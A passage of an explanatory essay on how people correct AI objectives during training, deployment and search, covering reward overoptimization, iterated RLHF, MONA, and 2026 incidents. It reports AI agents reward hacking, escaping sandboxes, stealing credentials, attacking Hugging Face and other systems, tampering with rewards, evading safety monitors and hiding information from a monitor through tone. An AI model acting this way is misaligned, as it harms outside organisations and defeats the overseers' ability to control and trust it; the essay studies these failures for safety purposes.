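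Engineers can use this arithmetic to decide when to halt a run. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If the gold score peaks after 1,000 updates, then after about 2,700 the model is no better than it was at the start. The engineers can take as long as they like to respond, provided the run stops near update 1,000. In the rate condition, ε is then the distance the policy moves per update, and δ is the number of updates between revisions. Gao and colleagues make a similar connection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They attribute most of the eventual fall in the gold score to outputs that lie beyond the reward model's training examples, and they compare this to a proxy that ignores features people care about.

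Predicting where the peak lies is harder. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and so a later peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. More comparisons helped after that, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons, so a developer can't use their work to calculate how much further it could safely optimize with another thousand comparisons.

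No value of d is safe in general either. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially. They also compared policies of two sizes and found that both peaked at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring about larger models, but none of their models was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and they caution that the formulas may stop holding for models that are. The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences.

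### What refitting the reward model gains

Gao and colleagues also calculated what periodic correction should achieve. Suppose engineers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and refit the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refitting therefore adds βd log k to the gold score at any given distance. The formula also implies that the peak moves to k times its original distance and becomes k times as high, though Gao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 2.2 to 5.3, and training could continue to d = 30 for a gain of 8.9. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds and leave its assumptions for others to test.

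Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop four times on a small language model, again with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, refitted the proxy reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences, provided the policy had restarted from its original weights each round. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels also beat the first round with the same number of labels, so both newer labels and more labels helped.

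The gains were smaller than Gao and colleagues' formula might suggest. They flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The formula assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, but when Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy did worst. It overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the next two. Its outputs had also lost variety, so later training had a narrower range of outputs to learn from. Moving the weights partway back towards their starting point helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimized most.

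A better reward model therefore does not reliably repair a policy that has already exploited a worse one. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and then training on the revised objective works better. Wolf and colleagues did not vary the length of a round, so their experiment doesn't show whether refitting the reward model every 1,000 steps would have prevented the damage. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, and their simulated judges did not reproduce human fatigue or changes of opinion.

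### A rising score gives no reason to halt

Both experiments had a gold score. On a real run, engineers see only the proxy score, and nobody halts a run that appears to be going well. This is a serious objection to the claim that people can keep pace by halting runs. To know when to halt, engineers need evidence from outside the objective, such as hidden tests or their own reading of the outputs.

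*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company looks for such evidence. It reports that in February 2026 engineers discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview. They had noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding more and more disclaimers to satisfy a reward intended to encourage honesty. The engineers restored a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments (tasks paired with programs that score the attempts) and resumed training. Anthropic had discovered only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack rewards.

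By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faults began to appear faster than they were fixed. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check. The check flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Halting solves the problem of fast updates but not the shortage of people to inspect the graders.

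An undetected fault in one training environment can lead a model to misbehave in others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them and then misbehaved elsewhere. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks in these tests. So if engineers repair a hackable grader late in a run, the model may still have a broader tendency to cheat.

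The experiment is a deliberate worst case, because the researchers selected environments with known faults and another language model simulated the results of the agent's actions. The model appeared aligned when it saw no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary behavioural audits therefore gave little indication that anything was wrong. The researchers recommend inspecting environments, monitoring transcripts and using *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach a broader habit of breaking rules. Anthropic also reports that environments designed to teach aligned behaviour substantially reduced reward hacking.

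### Approving steps instead of patching rewards

If people cannot find every fault, they can also give the model less reason to exploit the ones they miss. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual response to reward hacking as "patching", in which someone notices bad behaviour and changes the reward so that it no longer reinforces that behaviour. Patching fails when the overseer can't recognise the behaviour as bad, which is most likely when a hack takes several steps that each look harmless.

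MONA, which stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, changes what each step of an episode can earn. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

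The Google DeepMind researchers tried this in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step measured whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same answer, and then wrote code that passed them but failed hidden tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but did better on the hidden tests, even though both models had the same graders.

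In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. A monitor penalised any mention of it, but the ordinary model learned to convey it through the summary's tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's decisions changed, while the MONA model's did not. The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera that ended the episode and pushed in a second box for extra reward, but with MONA's one-step horizon it didn't.

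These results support the idea that step-by-step approval can make up for undetected faults. But the approval must not depend on what happens next. When the researchers based it on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, the agent learned to influence that copy through its summaries, and the hacking returned. The language-model experiments had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at the outset so that training had something to improve.

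MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that checks for the expected test cases and returns stored answers, which is how the shop's agent cheats on its fifty orders. People still have to find such hacks and patch the reward. They can divide the work into steps small enough to judge, but this increases the number of steps they have to review.

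MONA also reduces performance, because a model trained with it will miss good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. The researchers give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited. MONA does make good use of the time available during training, since an approval could come from a prediction market or a whole research project, which would take far too long if an agent needed an answer in live operation.

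### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI showed that a developer may be willing, as well as able, to halt a valuable training run. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The company also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the company's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the pause to strengthen the research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend monitoring. The largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

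Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The company told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

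OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access.

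These episodes show that leading developers can stop frontier training for days or weeks and are sometimes willing to, despite what OpenAI called great cost and delays to its research. They are weaker evidence that people can correct objectives in that time, because the companies mainly improved containment and monitoring, although OpenAI also mentioned better reward models. Anthropic's freeze in April is a closer example of correcting an objective, since its engineers spent that month repairing graders. The summer pauses also followed security incidents that were hard to overlook, while an objective that slowly teaches a model to write unreadable code gives no comparable warning.

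OpenAI has since set a deadline for stopping. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. An hour's delay matters little if the training run is only changing weights, but much more if it can reach outside systems.

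Monitoring creates another risk if developers also use it to set rewards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained against a scanner for malicious code might learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Anthropic says it modified its new classifier for training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

### What the training tasks never show

Halting training to correct the objective helps only if the fault shows up during training. Suppose the supplier trains its coding agent entirely on practice repositories with no live database attached. The objective does not cover customer records, but no attempt in training can delete any, so the fault appears in neither the score nor the transcripts. Refitting the reward model would not help, because the programmers would never see a pair of fixes in which only one deleted customer records.

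Anthropic encountered a gap of this kind with Claude 4, whose alignment training was, in the vast majority, ordinary chat data with no examples of an agent using tools. *Teaching Claude why* explains that this had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but not for agents. When researchers ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, its rate of misaligned behaviour as an agent fell only slightly and levelled off early. More training on the same data would have changed the model further without correcting the fault.

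Developers can respond by widening the range of training tasks and testing models in unfamiliar situations before release. This leaves fewer hidden omissions, but people can only include situations they think of. In its later account of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a misconfigured hacking exercise can't be solved within the permitted limits, so the model must give up or break the rules.

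## Correcting the objective of an agent that is acting in the world

A fault that slips through training does no damage until the model acts. People then have to correct it in real time, because customers and businesses can keep losing money, records or privacy while staff work out what went wrong. The important questions are how much harm occurs before the correction takes effect and whether anyone can undo that harm.

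Deployment in this sense begins with the first command that reaches a real system, even if the developer never releases the model. In July 2026, agents under internal test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The main model responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company never intended to release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that got into the systems of three organisations during tests, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

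Such tests can have fewer protections than a finished product. Both companies had switched off safeguards they apply to released models, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt of its coding product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level.

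To see how delay turns into harm, suppose the online shop's agent starts overcharging customers by a total of £200 a day. Staff take ten days to notice, three to trace the cause, and seven to agree on a new instruction and test it. If the harm accumulates at a steady rate h, then

harm before correction = h × (time to notice + time to trace + time to correct)

In this case that is £200 × 20, or £4,000. If staff halt the agent as soon as they notice, the harm is only £2,000, and the shop loses only the agent's work for the remaining ten days. A prompt stop prevents further harm while staff trace and correct the problem, but it can't prevent the harm done before anyone notices. The shop can also refund the overcharges. If the agent had deleted the order records instead, all the harm would have come at once, and the formula would not apply.

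### From a single approval to a new metric

People can correct a deployed agent in several ways. The corrections that reach further generally take longer.

| Correction | What changes | How long it takes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether one command runs | Seconds or minutes, before the command runs | The person may approve a harmful command |
| Interrupting a session | Whether the agent carries on | Seconds, if someone is watching | Earlier actions stand |
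| Changing permissions or instructions | What the agent can reach, or what people tell it to do | Hours: GPT-4o's new system prompt went out on the day the fault became clear | The model's tendencies stay the same |
| Rolling back the model | Which version runs | About a day for GPT-4o | The old version's faults return |
| Retraining | The model's tendencies | Unfinished for GPT-4o eight days after its release began | The new reward has omissions too |
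| Redefining the metric | What counts as success | About three years for Facebook's angry reaction | People may still disagree about what they want |

Approval and interruption control what one agent does now without changing its objective. An instruction such as "never change production data" slightly revises the objective by adding something it left out, and it can reach every new session at once. The agent may still disregard the instruction if training has rewarded the opposite, but taking away its database password works whether or not it obeys.

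Retraining can remove a bad tendency only if the reward penalises it. A developer that retrains on its users' reactions every five hours is still teaching the model whatever the existing reward favours. Redefining the metric can take longest, because people have to agree on what they want and may have to give up a number that has been rising.

Organisations can combine these corrections, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so that the fast ones limit harm while the slow ones are under way.

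### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains unusually detailed data on the two fastest corrections. The data come from sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from a sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single uses of an outside tool) by agents that other companies built on Claude.

Claude Code's default setting asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in rather than approving each action. It acknowledges that the figures could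 also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks or because the default setting pushes beginners towards approval.

A person watching an agent can correct it only while they are present. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so in most turns users have little time to interrupt and little reason to leave. But the 99.9th percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, which is long enough for a user to leave and miss the chance to interrupt.

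Few interruptions clearly revise the objective. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the user changed the requirements in only 5%. Some of the corrections may also have added a missing requirement, but most interruptions seem to concern how the agent does a task rather than what the task should achieve.

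The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful because correction doesn't then rely on a person noticing a problem first, but Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which are harder to oversee. These figures are probably too high, since Claude also made these classifications and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test results relatively easily.

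Having a person approve every action soon becomes impractical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Even when agents act more slowly, people tire of approval requests. The software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He prefers an automatic mode that spares users most of these requests, but notes that it would still not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

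OpenAI offers something similar in its coding product, where a second model reviews commands that need special permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each sampled run from the Hugging Face incident. Using a reviewer leaves people with fewer requests to consider, but they depend on it to flag the ones that matter.

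Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because the added friction may not improve safety. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it sells agents that are more useful with fewer interruptions. Still, the advice fits the data on experienced users, and Anthropic adds the condition that people must be able to monitor the agent and intervene.

### Where the time went in five cases

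Approval and interruption help when someone is watching a particular agent. In the following cases, faults developed or persisted while the right person wasn't looking. Some involve an incomplete objective, while others mainly involve weak containment.

In its first statement about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, quoted by Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI took three days from the start of the release to notice the fault, partly because it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could reach a great many people.

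Facebook took far longer to correct the weight it gave to angry reactions. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reconstructed what happened from internal documents. From 2017, the formula that ranked posts in the news feed counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. It did not consider whether a post was accurate or good for the people who saw it. An employee warned that year that favouring controversial posts might encourage abuse. In 2018, Facebook reduced the weight of all the emoji to four likes. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material, but the company did not cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and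 were just as active as before. The formula was easy to change, and most of the delay came from gathering evidence and reaching agreement.

The breach of Hugging Face shows that whether an attack is noticed can depend on who is looking. OpenAI's agents compromised its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack while it was happening and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could not yet identify the model responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

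OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI therefore took eight days from the start of the breach to notice it and one more to trace it.

The delay was much longer if we count from earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders shut the service down that day, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

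OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The account of May and June is largely OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

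OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to reward hacking. The agents were looking for answers to an evaluation that was supposed to measure whether they could solve its problems themselves. No model has ever solved any of a group of 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Such a goal obviously omits the security of other people's systems, but calling that omission the cause is an inference, since OpenAI does not analyse the incident in those terms. Its review also found that the models had increasingly learned during training to use shortcuts and probe their surroundings, a tendency that shutting down the evaluation did not change.

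In another incident, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal, part of the US public health-insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. These dates do not show that an omission in the objective caused the incident.

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its own test incidents, which happened in April 2026. It began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that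 nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The cause of Anthropic's incidents is disputed. The instructions omitted any limits on where the models could look for the answer. But the models also had a false description of their environment, and in July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later treated the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic also acknowledges a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which one of the same models took unauthorised actions during a test. A mistaken network setting cannot explain that case, because the test included internet access deliberately.

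| Case | From start to noticing | From noticing to tracing | From noticing to stopping | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 days | Early assessment after 5 days | Same night for new instructions, about 2 days for the rollback | Unfinished 8 days after the release began |
| Facebook's angry reaction | Warning in 2017, confirmed in 2019 | Confirmed in 2019 | No halt | September 2020 |
| Hugging Face breach, as seen by OpenAI | 8 days | 1 day | 5.5 hours to begin, 10 days to finish | Under way in late August |
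| Medicare portal | 6 to 11 weeks | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's tests | About 3 months | 1 day | Same day | Under way on 31 August |

### Stopping is quick once someone recognises the fault

A user can interrupt a coding session in seconds. Companies in these cases took hours or days to stop their systems, but noticing or fixing most of the faults took much longer. Stopping a system requires less knowledge than fixing it, so OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update before it understood what had gone wrong.

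The events of early July show why a stop may not last. OpenAI shut down the compromised service, repaired it and restarted the evaluations with the same kind of model and the same unsolvable tasks. The agents found another way out within about a day. Better permissions can be enough when an agent has no reason to get around them, but these agents had a reason.

Stopping a large organisation's AI systems also takes more than one command. OpenAI began halting the evaluation within hours of the alert on 19 July, but did not report until 23 July that all work with the family of research models had shut down. On 25 July it ended training and inference related to the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, and the training pauses followed in August. The company is now building tools to identify and halt evaluations across the organisation.

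The long delays before noticing had different causes, so they call for different remedies. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, yet it turned up evidence on its first day. The transcripts had been available for months, and the company could have found the incidents much sooner by searching them. Continuous automated monitoring should help with such faults. It would have helped less with GPT-4o, because nobody had made sycophancy a test for release, and someone would have had to decide beforehand to measure it.

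AI can also speed up tracing. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used a model it could run on its own computers. The analysis showed what the attackers had done, but identifying whose agents they were took a further exchange with OpenAI.

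Revising an objective cannot be sped up the way monitoring can when the hard part is deciding what people want. In 2019, Facebook's analysts could measure the harm associated with angry reactions, but the company still had to decide how much that harm mattered compared with other goals. Faster monitoring only gives people more time to make such decisions.

### An hour that nobody can take back

All these corrections reduce future harm, but some actions cause harm that no later correction can undo. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry. The registry's automatic security systems removed the code after about an hour, which was less time than OpenAI needed to begin stopping its evaluation in July. Before it was removed, the code had run on 15 real systems and exposed a company's credentials.

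Interrupting the agent during that hour might have spared some of those systems. But once the first one had run the code, no rollback, retraining or new metric could undo that. The company could replace its credentials to prevent further misuse, but they had already been exposed. Retraining can only make the next agent less likely to do the same thing.

Only a correction before publication could have prevented all the harm. A permission could have blocked publishing, or a person could have reviewed the agent's plan. But a reviewer might have approved the action as part of a simulation, because neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the test environment had internet access. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the code would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

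Another model in the same set of incidents did stop when it realised that its target was real, but by then it had already entered someone else's system. A third realised the same thing and continued. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. Most such emails do no harm. But rare actions become likely over long tasks. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in 100 actions would be

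1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Real actions are not independent, since some agents send emails all day and others never do. The calculation shows only that a small share of actions can affect a large share of tasks.

Because irreversible actions are rare, it is practical to require approval only for them. An agent that did this would make about eight requests per thousand actions instead of a thousand, and a person could give each one proper attention. A filter would still have to recognise those actions in advance, and one that missed one in ten would let through an irreversible action about once in every 1,250 actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the worst thing the agent could do. In Christiano's bound, faster retraining reduces k but does not change ρ, the largest loss from a single decision.

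### Raising the stakes gradually

An agent doesn't need dangerous powers on its first day. The online shop could first let the agent read its code, then edit a separate copy, then change the live checkout with approval, and later issue refunds of up to £20. At each stage, staff would learn what the objective leaves out while mistakes still do little harm. This is a good reply to the claim that people must match an agent's speed from the outset, because the agent's powers need to grow only as fast as people's evidence that it uses them well.

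Users already do something like this when they approve fewer of Claude Code's actions as they gain experience. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a trial phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback before a wider release.

But gradual expansion works only if the early stages reveal the problems that would matter later. GPT-4o's small trial only encouraged OpenAI to release it, because the trial measured users' immediate approval, which was part of the problem. A longer trial with the same measurements might have produced the same result. Similarly, the shop would learn little about whether its code is readable by counting passed tests for a month.

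Each stage must also last long enough for people to notice a fault. If that takes three months, as it did at Anthropic, four stages would take a year. If it takes as long as it did at Facebook, the agent would be obsolete before the second stage. Better monitoring can shorten the stages, but only for harms that appear quickly.

Rare faults also take many trials to detect. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If that rate applied to independent runs, a trial of 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of revealing the problem, and the shop would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The true number could be very different, since four of the six runs involved the same test and the same organisation, but a short trial without incidents would still be weak evidence of safety.

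Finally, the early stages have to be as safe as people think they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests that they believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic observes that a test can seem low-risk because all its targets are fictional. Anthropic's staff thought they were at a low-stakes stage when the agent could already reach other people's systems.

Limits built into the surrounding systems are therefore more dependable than limits that exist only in instructions or in the operator's beliefs. The shop can have its payment provider reject any refund above £20 and cap the daily total. It can also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. If it keeps deleted records for a month in a backup that the agent cannot reach, a deletion can be reversed as long as someone notices it within that month.

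## Correcting search within a single episode

An agent that is still comparing plans has not yet sent an email or deleted a record, so people could correct it without repairing anything. But they rarely see the comparison. A program can write, score and discard dozens of plans before anyone opens a log, and the person who asked for the work receives one plan with a good score.

### How the best-scoring draft exploits an omission

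The search keeps whichever draft has the highest proxy score, so it can exploit an omission in that score without any change to the model's weights. Suppose the online shop's agent writes twenty fixes for the delivery-fee fault. One rewrites the calculation cleanly but mishandles one unusual order, so it passes 49 of the 50 tests. Another leaves the old calculation in place, adds forty special rules and passes all 50. The program keeps the second because the score doesn't measure readability.

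Selection alone produces the unreadable code, whether or not the model aimed for it. The shop's staff might have been happy to handle one odd order by hand in exchange for code they could maintain, but they never learn that they had the choice. The clean draft, which would have shown them what their objective left out, was among the nineteen the program threw away.

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used alongside reinforcement learning. The standard expression for how far choosing the best of n independent drafts moves the policy is

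KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the KL divergence by ranking all possible drafts by proxy score and letting u be a draft's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n drafts is n·u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draft to fall at percentile u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the chosen drafts, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.84 nats for 16 drafts and 5.91 for 1,000.

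Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, such as yes and no, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. The expression is close when every output is unlikely, as with long programs, so that the model hardly ever writes the same draft twice.

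These distances are tiny compared with those in training, where Wolf and colleagues' policy went wrong at about 200 nats, but they can still matter. In the earlier example, where one draft in twenty relies on stored answers, the best of 16 drafts relies on them 56% of the time, at a distance of less than 2 nats. The drafts may also take only seconds to write.

Beirami and colleagues' formula for the chosen draft also implies that selecting among n drafts can make an output at most n times as likely as it was in a single draft. Best-of-16 therefore cannot make a plan common if the model writes it only once in a million attempts.

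### When more drafts make the result worse

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of search to an auction. The winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most, and the winning draft is often the one that the proxy overestimates most. Let r(u) be the true value of a draft at percentile u of the proxy score. The chosen draft's average true value is

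f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

As n grows, this average gives more weight to the top of the proxy scale. Khalaf and colleagues conclude that if true value rises with the proxy score at the bottom of the scale and falls at the top, extra drafts help at first and then do harm. If it rises at both ends, extra drafts keep helping, and if it falls at both ends, any search lowers true value. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, extra drafts do harm at first and then help.

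In one of their examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best possible draft is worth 1. That draft sits at the 92nd percentile of the proxy score, and the drafts above it get steadily worse. Their formulas give these results:

| Drafts | Distance (nats) | Average proxy percentile | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 92 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | 0.67 |
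| 156 | 4.06 | 99.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

The proxy score rises at every step, but by 156 drafts the actual quality of the result has fallen back to that of the model's first attempt. With 1,000 drafts it is far worse.

The paper's main theorem, that f has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose drafts are worth 1 in the bottom half of the proxy scale, 0 from there to the 95th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. The average true value is then 0.55 for one draft, 0.24 for four, 0.90 for 100 and 0.37 for 1,000, so it turns twice. The theorem does hold when true value itself turns at most once along the proxy scale, as in the table. Results from two or three budgets may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at others.

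Khalaf and colleagues propose *hedging*, which means relying only partly on the proxy. One way is to stop at the number of drafts where true value peaks. Another is *soft best-of-n*, which picks a draft at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is close to zero, all drafts are almost equally likely to be picked, and when λ is very large, the highest-scoring draft is almost always picked. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates the best setting from a sample of drafts with both proxy and true scores.

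They tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, after altering the proxy so that it ranked the top 5% of summaries in the wrong order. With about 50 or more drafts, the tuned soft method beat plain best-of-n by about 10%. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning reached the peak true score in cases where extra drafts eventually did harm, but the best setting was not to search at all when the proxy conflicted with the true score throughout.

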